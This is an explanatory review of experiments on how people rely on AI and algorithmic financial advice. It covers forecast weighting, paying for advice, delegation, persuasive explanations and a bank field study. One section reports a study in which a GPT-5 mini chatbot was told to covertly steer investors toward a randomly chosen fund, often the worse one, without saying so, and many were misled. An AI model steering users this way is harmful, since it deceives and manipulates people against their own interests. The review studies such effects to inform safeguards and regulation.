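They also calculated each person's weight of advice, which is the share of the suggested change that the person made. Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen. The average weight was 0.51 among people who revised, and 0.41 when everyone else is counted as zero. The recommendation that people had not seen had essentially no influence on their changes, so they were not just having second thoughts that happened to match the advice.

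### More risk, but no clear improvement

People who saw the aggressive recommendation allocated about 14 percentage points more of their savings to high-risk products than people who saw the conservative one. Their expected annual return was 1.2 points higher, and the standard deviation of their returns, a measure of risk, was 2.1 points higher. The AI model someone consults could therefore noticeably change how much risk they take with their retirement savings.

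The researchers measured portfolio quality by the Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the return. The two groups' final portfolios did not differ detectably on this measure. It is also unclear which recommendation was better. The conservative one had the higher Sharpe ratio if the products' returns were uncorrelated, but the lower one if every pair of products had a correlation of 0.2. The right amount of risk also depends on the saver, so the experiment can't show whether people followed the AI too much or too little.

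About 27% of participants believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%.

### A paragraph of reasons

Half of the participants also saw a paragraph below the table giving the AI's rationale. Pass-through was 0.41 with a rationale and 0.32 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .18). The implied 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.04 to 0.22, so the rationale may have had no effect, or it may have raised pass-through by as much as two-thirds.

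The rationales did little to help people judge the advice. Both described the portfolio as a balance between return and safety, although one portfolio had three times as much in high-risk products as the other. According to the aggressive rationale, four products were left out because of high volatility or a tendency towards negative returns. But 30% of that portfolio was in Product 11, which was more volatile than three of those four. A careful reader might have trusted the AI less as a result. A better test of reasons would use an explanation with information that isn't in the table, such as how the portfolio would have done in a market crash.

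### Explanations written to persuade

An AI can also write its reasons in a more persuasive style. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested such explanations on two tasks that were not financial decisions. Some of the 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a class, and others predicted whether people in census records earned more than a certain income. All saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

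People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was not quite significant, and extremely persuasive ones had no clear effect, perhaps because people found them overdone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason in an exploratory analysis. Explanations had made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, by at least as much as when it was right. An invented example shows how this can cancel out the benefit when the AI is right 70% of the time:

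| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right | 80% | 83% |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 50% | 57% |
| Follows the AI overall | 71% | 75% |
| Person's final accuracy | 71% | 71% |

The explanation makes people follow the AI more often, but the extra correct answers (70% × 3 points) and the extra mistakes (30% × 7 points) cancel out.

Reliance on wrong predictions has to rise more than twice as much as reliance on correct ones to cancel the benefit completely. If both had risen by 5 points, accuracy would have improved by 2 points, which this experiment could easily have missed. The results therefore don't rule out a benefit from explanations. Designers usually hope that explanations will help people spot the AI's mistakes, and the results do suggest that they didn't.

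### More use or better decisions

A designer judged by how many people use an AI has good reason to let users adjust its forecasts, and perhaps to add a neutral explanation. Whether users benefit depends on how accurate the AI is compared with them. For example, if people typically miss a share price by 8% and the AI misses it by 10%, each person who switches to the AI adds 2 percentage points to their error. A feature that raises use from 40% to 70% would then raise the average added error across everyone from 0.8 to 1.4 points. Giving reasons can do similar harm if the AI's reasons favor a worse product.

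Even with a good AI, the best design depends on whether people can refuse its forecasts. If they can, letting them make small adjustments may be worth some lost accuracy because more people will use the forecasts. If an employer or bank applies the forecasts automatically, nobody needs to be persuaded to use them, and letting people adjust them improves accuracy only if those people know something the AI doesn't.

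To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to measure both how many people use the AI and how accurate the final forecasts are, and to compare that accuracy with the AI's accuracy alone. When testing explanations, the experimenter should also report separately how often people accept the AI's correct forecasts and how often they accept its incorrect ones. A good explanation should widen the gap between these two rates, even if people accept fewer forecasts overall.

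## Charging for advice, and giving bad advice

Most of the forecasts described so far were free, so people risked little by looking at them. Experimenters can test for over-reliance more directly by charging for a forecast and checking whether it was worth the price. They can also have an AI promote a clearly worse option and count how many people choose it.

### Asking people what a forecast is worth

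Hanaki and colleagues sold share-price forecasts to students and measured their willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would still buy. They used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which the price comes from a random draw, because simply asking people for this figure doesn't work well. People have a reason to name a low figure if they expect to pay it, and can name any figure if they expect to pay nothing.

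Students stated a value between 0.0 and 10.0 points. For each graph, the computer then drew a price between 0.1 and 10.0, with every price equally likely. If the price was no higher than the stated value, the student paid that price and saw the forecast. Otherwise the student paid nothing and didn't see it.

A student who states a maximum price of 4.0 points buys the forecast 40% of the time, because 40 of the 100 possible prices are 4.0 or lower. The average price paid is 2.05 points. Students lost one point for each percentage point of error, so the forecast has to cut the error by about two percentage points to offset its price.

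The stated value determines whether the student buys but not how much the student pays, which makes honesty the best policy. If a forecast is really worth 4 points to someone, these are the results of stating different values:

| Stated value | Chance of buying | Average price when buying | Average gain per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 20% | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| 4.0 | 40% | 2.05 | 0.78 |
| 6.0 | 60% | 3.05 | 0.57 |
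| 10.0 | 100% | 5.05 | −1.05 |

Someone who states 2.0 misses some bargains, and someone who states 6.0 sometimes pays more than the forecast is worth.

The mechanism rewards people for stating what they believe, even if it is wrong. A student who mistakenly expects a forecast to save 5 points should state 5.0. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows that the average answer can mislead researchers when buyers don't yet know what a product is worth to them. Many people also misunderstand the rule. Hanaki and colleagues told students to ask themselves whether they would buy at 0.1, then at 0.2, and so on until the answer changed to no.

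### The highest price for the least useful forecasts

The first experiment ran from October 2023 to June 2024 with 311 students at Osaka University. Each student forecast ten share prices, stated a value for advice, and then forecast the same ten prices again, with advice on the graphs where they had bought it. They then did the same with ten new graphs. Students had 10 points per graph to spend on advice and kept any they didn't spend.

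One group of 106 people could buy an algorithm's forecasts. Another 103 people could buy the average forecast of 198 certified securities analysts, and the remaining 102 could buy the average forecast of 233 students at their own university. None of them knew how accurate the forecasts were. The table shows results for the first ten graphs, with gains and losses per forecast bought.

| Source | Average stated value | Weight of advice | Gain from better accuracy | Result after paying |
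|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | about 0.8 | 0.07 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | about 0.8 | 0.94 | −2.17 |
| Students | 3.02 | 0.57 | 1.21 | −1.43 |

Students paid an average of about 3.1 points for an algorithm's forecast that raised their score by less than a tenth of a point. Buyers of the other forecasts also lost points. The researchers estimated that the algorithm's advice was not worth buying at any price, and that advice from analysts or students was worth buying only for people who stated values below 2.

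Before collecting data, Hanaki and colleagues predicted that students would value the analysts' forecasts most. The students instead valued the algorithm's most, though its lead over the analysts was only marginally significant (p = .095). They clearly valued both more than forecasts from students, even though the students' forecasts helped buyers at least as much as the analysts' did.

The human forecasts were hard to beat because each was an average of 198 people's forecasts of the same price, which cancels out many individual errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single analyst or student would have given better advice than the algorithm.

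Carelessness could explain part of the overpayment. Share prices are close to unpredictable, so the right value for the advice was near zero. Nobody could state less than zero, so any careless or uncertain answer counted as overpaying. The algorithm's average of 4.97 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, where people who have no idea might well put their answer. Students also lost little money by overpaying. Only one of the four sets of ten forecasts counted for payment, so each wasted point cost a student an average of 1.5 yen, or about one US cent. But carelessness doesn't explain why students offered so much more for the algorithm's forecasts than for those of other students.

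Even after seeing their scores on the first ten graphs, students still overpaid for the algorithm's advice on average. The more their accuracy had improved with the advice, the more they offered for it the second time, by about 0.29 points for each extra point gained. Students who had stated low values for the advice had seen few of the forecasts, so they had little chance to learn whether it was any good.

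### Shorter descriptions and more feedback

In February 2026, Hanaki and colleagues ran a second experiment with 201 students to find out whether impressive descriptions or poor feedback had caused the overpayment. Half of the students read in the original descriptions that the algorithm had learned from up to 20 years of share prices and that the analysts had completed special courses and exams. The others read only that the forecasts came from an algorithm or from human experts.

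Students now stated a value for each of 20 graphs separately. After each one, they saw the true price, the adviser's forecast (even if they had not bought it), and how many points they had gained or lost after any payment for it. They also had to earn their 10 points first by dragging 20 on-screen sliders into position, because people may spend money more freely if they haven't worked for it.

The longer descriptions did not raise the stated values. In the first round, students who had read them offered an average of 3.0 points for the algorithm's forecast and 3.8 for the analysts', compared with 5.0 and 4.2 in the first experiment. Hanaki and colleagues suggest that the new design reduced curiosity and the temptation to spend free points. The cause of the fall is uncertain, however, because they changed several things at once and at least a year and a half had passed between the experiments.

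Unlike in the first experiment, students valued the algorithm's and the experts' advice similarly, and they relied more on the experts' forecasts (a weight of 0.71 without the description and 0.77 with it) than on the algorithm's (0.62 and 0.59). The researchers' main conclusion, that people value an algorithm's advice most highly, therefore depends on the first experiment.

Frequent feedback lowered stated values only slightly, by about 0.03 to 0.04 points per round, or less than one point over the whole experiment. Buyers of both kinds of forecast continued to lose points on average. Students offered more for the algorithm's advice if it had made their earlier forecasts more accurate, but whether the improvement had covered the price did not affect their offers.

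Advice helped less in the last ten rounds, and the algorithm's advice no longer improved accuracy significantly. Hanaki and colleagues attribute this to the students' better first forecasts, which scored an average of about 12.5 points in the first ten rounds and 14.5 in the last ten. Part of that rise probably came from easier graphs. Based on the prices the researchers list, always submitting the last price on the graph would have scored about 14.2 points in the first ten rounds and 15.2 in the last ten, so easier graphs could account for roughly half of the students' improvement. Students could see the last price without paying, and submitting it would have beaten their average first forecast in both halves.

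Hanaki and colleagues suggest that regulators set standards for disclosing how well advice performs, including its cost and net benefit. Disclosure may not be enough, because students in their second experiment saw this information after every round and still overpaid. A running total might work better, since the result of any one forecast is mostly luck.

### Paying someone else to decide

People who buy a forecast still make the final decision themselves. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020) studied whether people would also hand over the decision. They recruited 550 people from Sweden's working population, who made 25 investments by dividing 100 kronor among assets whose payoffs depended on a coin toss. Participants could then replace their own choices with an agent's. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three kinds of agent.

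| Agent | Share who delegated | Average willingness to pay among those who delegated | Average if everyone else would have paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professional with a flat fee | 16.9% | 31.3 kronor | 5.3 kronor |
| Finance professional who earned the same as the client | 25.9% | 33.3 kronor | 8.6 kronor |
| Investment algorithm | 37.9% | 34.8 kronor | 13.2 kronor |

More people delegated to the algorithm than to either kind of professional. Those who delegated then stated how much they would pay, up to 50 kronor. A random draw set the price, much as in the Osaka experiments. The amounts people stated did not differ significantly between the agents.

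Only the 148 people who had chosen to delegate stated a price, which left the least interested people out of the comparison. The prices therefore don't show that people valued the agents equally. If we count those who didn't delegate as willing to pay nothing, as in the last column, people valued the algorithm about two and a half times as much as the professional with a flat fee. Hanaki and colleagues avoided this problem by asking everyone for a value.

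Choosing the algorithm was reasonable in this task because the odds and payoffs were known, so the algorithm could calculate the portfolio with the highest expected profit at the client's chosen level of risk. Professionals given the same instruction about risk often built portfolios with very different risks. Since the algorithm had nothing to forecast, its popularity is weak evidence about how people would treat an AI's share-price forecasts.

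*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar preference in a lending game, where lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person. But borrowers were less likely to repay when lenders had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm, because they thought the lender had made little effort. Delegating to an algorithm could therefore lose a lender money even if the algorithm judged borrowers as well as a person would.

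### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

It is often hard to say whether people were right to follow a share-price forecast. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by using two index funds, one of which was always better for a given investor. Their online experiment ran in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 acted as investors and the rest acted as human advisers or represented a bank.

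In each of six periods, investors received 100 units of experimental money, decided how much to put into an index fund, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase plus 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units plus 3%.

Both funds grow at the same rate, so only the fees matter. After fees, someone who invests 50 units per period has 43.7 units growing with A ((50 − 2) × 0.91) and 42.7 with B ((50 − 6) × 0.97). Someone who invests 100 units has 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. Provider A is better for amounts up to 66, and provider B for 67 or more, however the index performs.

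The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model now well behind the best ones. When the researchers asked it to identify the better provider, it was right 99% of the time. In the experiment, however, they told it to subtly steer each investor towards one provider, chosen at random, and never to mention this. Investors had to send the chatbot between one and ten messages.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. This table shows the share who did so with each kind of adviser:

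| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant, paid for success | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser, paid for success | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Both chatbots pushed the share well below 63.7% when they promoted the worse provider. This is direct evidence of over-reliance, because these investors would have done better on average without the advice.

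Investors did not lose much by following bad advice, though. If the index grew at its expected rate, choosing the wrong provider cost someone who invested 100 units per period about 6 pence, and it never cost anyone more than about 9 pence. Few people would check a chatbot's arithmetic to save so little, but they might be more careful when choosing a retirement fund.

### Who was easiest to mislead

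The chatbot's effect depended on how much people invested. Without advice, 87.7% of those who invested at least 67 units per period chose the better provider, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Among those who invested less, only 28.1% chose the better provider when they had no advice. Good advice raised this to 74.4% with the ordinary chatbot and 85.6% with the bank's chatbot.

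The larger investors also tended to know more about finance. idw's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a summary from the University of Bayreuth, where the researchers work, concludes that AI can mislead even financially capable people. That may be true, but this comparison is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Without advice, 88% of the larger investors and 72% of the smaller ones chose provider B. Greubel and colleagues note that many may have just picked the lower percentage fee, which happens to be the right choice for large amounts. So when the chatbot's advice changed a larger investor's choice, it did not necessarily override their financial knowledge.

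Investors were not very good at noticing bad advice. They rated their satisfaction with the ordinary chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it had promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one. The difference is statistically significant, but people were fairly satisfied either way, so a bank or regulator could not rely on low ratings to reveal bad advice.

### Disclosing the bank's interest

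Companies often have to disclose conflicts of interest so that customers know when to be sceptical. Greubel and colleagues expected such a disclosure to weaken the chatbot's influence. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant represented the bank and would receive a real £2.50 bonus depending on what the investor chose.

The disclosure did not noticeably protect investors. When the advice was bad, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two chatbots was about −7 to 9 percentage points, so a modest benefit is still possible. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which persuasive chatbots made people more likely to choose sponsored products, and telling people about the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

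The wording of the disclosure may have made it hard to use. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which provider would earn the bank that bonus. They could not tell whether the advice was biased or happened to be in their own interest, so they could only trust it less in general. A warning such as "the bank earns more if you choose provider A" would let them check whether the bank was recommending the provider that earned it more.

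The experiment also can't separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of naming a bank. Some people may trust a bank's chatbot more than one from an unknown source, which could offset any suspicion the disclosure caused. A third version, with a bank's chatbot and no disclosure, would show whether this happened.

Greubel and colleagues propose that companies check for clearly inferior products instead of relying on customers to be sceptical. If two products offer the same benefits and one always costs the customer more, an AI system should not recommend the more expensive one unless the company can document a reason specific to that customer. This check would have caught the bad advice in this experiment. It would be much harder to apply to share-price forecasts, because nobody knows in advance which forecast is worse.

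### Why the chatbot was more persuasive

The bank's chatbot moved people further than ordinary participants did, by 9.9 percentage points when the advice was good and 13.6 points when it was bad. Investors knew in both cases that someone else could profit from their choice. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors spoke to one. The professionals were almost as persuasive as the chatbots when promoting the worse provider, and the difference was not significant.

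The researchers compared the conversations to try to explain the chatbot's advantage. Most investors sent only one message, whether their adviser was a chatbot or a person, so the advantage did not come from exchanging more messages. The chatbot wrote longer replies, used more analytical language, and mentioned fees more often (in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for people). But differences in the types of argument and style of language did not explain its advantage.

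The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate each adviser's persuasiveness from 1 to 9 without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the people 4.7. Each extra point on this scale was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted provider. When the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the chatbots' advantage over people fell from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. When they also adjusted for language style, the advantage was 6.3 points.

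This is only suggestive evidence that better arguments made the difference. GPT-5 mini rated conversations in which it had often written the advice, and it might give higher ratings to its own style. The researchers got similar results with another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which reduces this concern, but both models might rate the same kind of writing highly. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI, which may have contributed to the difference.

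### Over-reliance and algorithm aversion

These results contradict the broad claim that people avoid algorithms when money is at stake. Swedish investors preferred an algorithm to finance professionals, students in the first Osaka experiment offered at least as much for an algorithm's forecasts as for analysts', and a chatbot persuaded many people to choose a worse fund. People can also rely too much on an algorithm when its forecasts are free, as students did with the inaccurate algorithm in the experiment by Tse and colleagues.

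These studies don't contradict the narrower finding by Dietvorst and colleagues, which concerns people who have seen a good algorithm err. The Swedish investors and the chatbot users had not seen their adviser fail before they decided, and neither had the first group of Osaka students when they first stated a value. Students in the second Osaka experiment did see the algorithm's mistakes, but its advice was worth less than they paid for it, so when they lowered their offers they were correcting for overpaying, not rejecting a better forecaster. They also had good reason to rely more on the experts, whose advice improved their accuracy more than the algorithm's did.

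The same person could easily pay too much for an untested algorithm and then give up on a good one after a few bad forecasts. To observe this, researchers would need to sell forecasts from an algorithm that clearly predicts better than its customers do, and record how much the customers offer before and after each error.

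## What these experiments can and cannot show

An experiment can show that a label or a percentage changed how closely people followed an AI without showing that the change was a mistake. It may also leave open why people reacted as they did, and whether they would do the same with their savings. Each conclusion needs a different design:

| Conclusion | What the experiment needs |
|---|---|
| A cue changes reliance | Random assignment of the cue, with everything else kept the same |
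| People rely too much or too little | A best choice that participants could have worked out from what they knew |
| They do so for a particular reason | Random assignment of something that changes only that reason |
| They would do it with their own money | A real decision about their own savings |

Most experiments with random assignment can show that a cue changes reliance. Far fewer can support the other conclusions.

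### When reliance counts as a mistake

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) propose that researchers call people's decisions biased only if a perfectly rational person with the same information could identify the best choice. To judge a financial forecast, that person would need to know how likely each outcome was before the forecast, how often the AI is right and how the experimenter will calculate the payment. By this standard, accepting a wrong forecast from a very accurate AI is not in itself a mistake.

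Hullman and colleagues applied their standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the original researchers concluded that people's decisions fell short in some way. Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information in at least one condition to support that conclusion.

The German experiment by Filiz and colleagues comes close to the standard, because students knew the price formula and how often the computer would be wrong. So does the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, in which fees alone determined which fund was better. The Osaka students studied by Tse and colleagues did not know how their own errors were related to the algorithm's, which they needed to know to decide how much weight to give its forecasts. Tse and colleagues can therefore show that following the bad algorithm cost students money, but not that a rational student with the same information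 would have ignored it.

Real investors lack this information too, so an experimenter may leave it out to make the task realistic. Doing so is a good way to find out what people do and what it costs them, but it doesn't justify calling their behaviour a bias.

Experimenters should also judge people by the same rule that determines their pay. Otherwise, participants may look foolish for doing what the payment encouraged.

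### Gambles instead of forecasts

In the experiments by Kamada and colleagues, the AI's accuracy was the odds of a gamble. Participants never saw a forecast and had none of their own to defend, so these experiments can't show when people reject an AI's forecast because they trust their own judgement more.

The argument for such simple tasks is that they isolate one cause. Someone who turns down a real forecast may doubt its stated accuracy, think they know better or dislike taking risks. In a gamble with known odds, no one can know better, so the choice has fewer possible explanations.

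Researchers could then make the task more realistic one step at a time. One group would value an ordinary gamble. A second would value the same gamble described as following an AI, and a third would also see the AI's forecast. A fourth group would make their own forecasts first. If only the fourth group behaved differently, having an opinion of their own would probably be part of the reason.

### Unpaid choices

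Kamada and colleagues paid their crowd workers nothing extra for choosing well, which is common in this kind of research. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers about crowd workers who made decisions with an AI. Of the 88 that describe the workers' pay, 47 mention both a fixed payment and a bonus, and most of the rest mention only a fixed payment.

Researchers disagree about how much real payment affects people's choices between gambles. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury in which people were more cautious with large sums than with small ones when the money was real, but about equally cautious with both when it was imaginary. People who imagine gambling for 4,000 may therefore accept risks they would avoid in reality. However, *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*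 (2023) reports no significant difference between paid and unpaid choices on four standard tasks, whether participants were private investors, professional investors or students.

Pay seems to affect how much people rely on advice, but not always in the same direction. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) gave almost 1,500 people a price estimation task. Those whose pay depended on their performance relied more on the algorithm than those with fixed pay. An earlier abstract of the study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, mentions experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which performance pay seemed to have the opposite effect, making people put effort into their own judgements instead of using the algorithm. More recently, the question-answering experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*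 gave preliminary evidence that paying for correct answers made people less willing to rely on the AI's advice.

These results could be consistent if payment makes people think harder about whether the advice is good, and so follow good advice more and bad advice less. In the question-answering experiments, people who were paid for accuracy did give more correct answers. If this explanation is right, the error in unpaid experiments would depend on the quality of the advice, so we couldn't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

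### Who takes part, and what an average hides

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used members of the public or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Professional investors might react differently. They may have information that the AI lacks, and Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm than the public did.

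This is a smaller problem for financial forecasts than for medical scans, because many people who ask an AI about money are not professionals. Choi and colleagues also recruited people who already choose their own pension investments. Random assignment works as well with students as with anyone else, so a student sample can show that a cue affected those students. We should be much less confident that the effect would be the same size in other people.

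An average acceptance rate or weight of advice can also hide large differences between participants. In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, for example, the average included the fifth of participants who changed nothing. Likewise, if a cue raises average acceptance from 50% to 60%, everyone may have accepted one more forecast in ten, or a tenth of participants may have switched from rejecting every forecast to accepting every one.

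If an experiment asks each person for only one decision, a 50% acceptance rate could mean that everyone has a 50% chance of accepting each forecast, or that half of the people always accept and half never do. Experimenters can tell these cases apart by asking each person for several decisions. With ten forecasts, the number each person accepts has a standard deviation of about 1.6 in the first case and 5 in the second.

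### A savings bank's customers

Some of these objections don't apply to *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, a field experiment by Yang, Bauer, Li and Hinz with a large German savings bank. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict whether a borrower would fail to repay, using seven facts such as the borrower's income. Its predictions were right for about 73% of loans outside its training data.

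Next, 27 of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, before and after seeing the AI's risk rating. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were about as accurate as the AI's. The researchers then picked ten loans and, for each, used the recommendation bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's rating.

In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers in two branches. The analysis covers 130 of them. For each of the ten loans, customers received €100 and decided whether to invest, then saw the advice and decided again. At least one customer in ten would win a lottery that paid according to one of these decisions. The researchers used real past loans, so they already knew which borrowers had repaid.

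The researchers randomly assigned 45 customers to advice from the AI alone and 42 to advice from a banker working with the AI. Another 43 received the same advice as the second group, but its description mentioned only the banker. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice and risk ratings, 79% of final decisions matched the advice when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone.

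The table shows the estimated differences after the researchers adjusted for customers' first decisions and other characteristics. The confidence intervals are based on the reported standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference in decisions that matched the advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Banker with AI, compared with AI alone: all loans | +15.5 points | 6 to 25 |
| The same, riskier loans | +21.3 points | 10 to 33 |
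| The same, safer loans | +9.4 points | −3 to 22 |
| Banker with AI, compared with banker alone | −5.4 points | −13 to 2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a banker's involvement matters especially for risky investments. The effect was significant for riskier loans and not for safer ones, but if we treat the two estimates as independent, the gap between them is not significant (about 12 points, with a confidence interval from −5 to 29). Risk may well change the effect, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

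The 15.5-point estimate may also be too high. With a standard error of 4.6 points, an estimate had to exceed about 9 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 7 points, any significant positive result would have exaggerated it. In 2024, the researchers repeated the comparison online with 87 German speakers, giving both groups the same advice and stated accuracy of about 70%. The estimate was 7.1 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 13. Combining the two estimates, weighted by their precision, gives an effect of about 10 points.

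Customers advised by a banker with AI also earned 45% more, according to the researchers. That figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of payoffs, which gives a lot of weight to total losses. If the share of decisions ending in a total loss fell from 12% to 4%, and every other decision paid €100, the average payoff would rise by 9%, from €88 to €96, but this method would give a rise of about 45%. The gain also depended on the quality of the advice, which was right for seven of the ten loans.

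### What the bank experiment adds

The bank's customers behaved much as one would expect from Önkal and colleagues' 2009 experiment, in which people followed share-price forecasts less when the source was a statistical method instead of an expert. The result fits less well with Merkle's finding that people followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a professional's. The field experiment predated ChatGPT, which might explain some of the difference, but the online repeat took place long after ChatGPT's release.

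The drop when customers learned that the banker had used AI was small and not statistically significant, though it was in the same direction as Stradi and Verdickt's result for analysts with AI. The descriptions also differed in more than the use of AI, since customers who read about the AI saw its accuracy, while those who read only about the banker learned of the banker's experience and financial interest in good advice.

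The reason for the banker's influence remains uncertain. In the online repeat, participants expected AI to be right about 70% of the time and bankers less than 70%, so a belief that bankers are more accurate doesn't explain the result. Yang and colleagues attribute the banker's influence mainly to emotional trust, especially among people who were unsure of their own decisions. But adjusting for emotional trust reduced the effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points. They also measured trust after the decisions and could not assign it at random, so people may have reported more trust in an adviser because they had just followed the advice.

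The experiment comes closer than most to showing what people do with their own money, since its participants were customers in their own bank. But they were investing money the researchers had given them, and could not lose any of their own. They also saw the advice without having to ask for it. The experiment did not test how people respond to different accuracy figures or wordings, so it offers no support for the laboratory findings on those questions.

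### AI in 2009 and AI in 2026

Participants in older experiments compared a person with a statistical method that produced a number, but in 2026 many people think of an AI as something they can talk to. Findings about how much people expect from an AI are therefore more likely to be out of date than findings about how they treat a stated percentage. The latter may still apply, because 80% means the same thing no matter what made the forecast.

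A conversation also makes it harder to keep the advice the same for everyone. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and others decided without discussing it. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in a conversation, the average was £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. The researchers think the model adapted to what people told it.

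People rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant. An experimenter who had collected only the ratings would have greatly overestimated ChatGPT's influence. However, a donation has no correct answer, so people might respond differently to forecasts.

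A newer problem is that participants may not believe a human label. In the same experiment, the researchers truthfully told everyone that the study involved no deception, yet only 64% of those who chatted with a person believed it was a person. If the others react as they would to an AI, a true label effect of 10 points will be measured as about 6. Experimenters who compare AI with human advice should therefore ask participants whether they think the advice came from a person or an AI.

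### Accuracy that may not last

An AI's accuracy on past data may not hold when markets change. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time in calm months and 60% of the time in turbulent ones, and four out of five months are calm. Its overall accuracy is 80%. An investor who follows it less during a crash is using information that the overall figure leaves out, but may appear to rely on the AI too little.

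The bank's AI learned from loans listed up to the end of 2018, and the researchers measured its accuracy on other loans from the same years. The 73% figure was fair for the experiment because customers were judging loans from that test set, but it doesn't show how well the AI would have done on new loans in 2021. Language models are also hard to test on past share prices, because their training data may include those prices. The test could then measure memorization instead of forecasting ability.

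Experimenters can avoid most of these problems within a study by testing the AI on data from after its training and showing people a random sample of its forecasts from that test. The stated accuracy will then be true of the forecasts people see, but it may not hold in next year's market.

### A study that could answer more

A better study would show real forecasts, pay people for good decisions and measure how accurate they are without help. Loan repayments would suit it better than share prices, which are so hard to predict that following a good forecast may barely pay. It could work like this:

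1. Participants predict whether each of 20 borrowers repaid a loan, then learn how many they got right.
2. The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of two AIs, one right 75% of the time and the other 55%. They also randomly describe its accuracy in terms of right or wrong forecasts, such as "right in 75 cases out of 100" or "wrong in 25 cases out of 100".
3. For ten new loans, participants give their own answer, see the AI's forecast and give a final answer.
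4. Participants estimate how many of the AI's next 100 forecasts will be right.
5. The researchers draw one of the final answers at random and pay the participant if it is correct.

Researchers should choose borrowers so that half repaid, and should tell participants this. If most had repaid, someone could do well by always predicting repayment. With an even split, a person who is right 60% of the time should usually accept the better AI's forecasts and reject the worse one's, if the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the errors are related, researchers can use a trial run to measure how often the AI is right when it disagrees with people like the participants, and give some participants this more useful figure.

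Asking for people's own answers first also gives them more reason to engage with the task. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) warns that crowd workers have less reason to do so when they see the advice together with the question, which can make over-reliance look more common than it is. The estimate in step 4 would show whether people had misread "wrong in 25 cases" as a success rate.

Twenty practice loans give only a rough idea of a participant's ability. A person who is right 60% of the time could easily score from 8 to 16 out of 20. The researchers can improve their estimate by adding the ten first answers from step 3, but participants would still have to decide without knowing their own accuracy precisely.

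This study would not show what people do with their own savings. To find that out, a bank could randomly vary how it describes an AI tool's accuracy to customers who are already investing their own money, and record how many open the forecast and how many follow it.

### How many people it would take

Suppose researchers expect one version of a cue to produce an acceptance rate of 70% and another to produce 60%. With one decision per person, they need:

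people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. Detecting a difference half as large requires a sample about four times as large.

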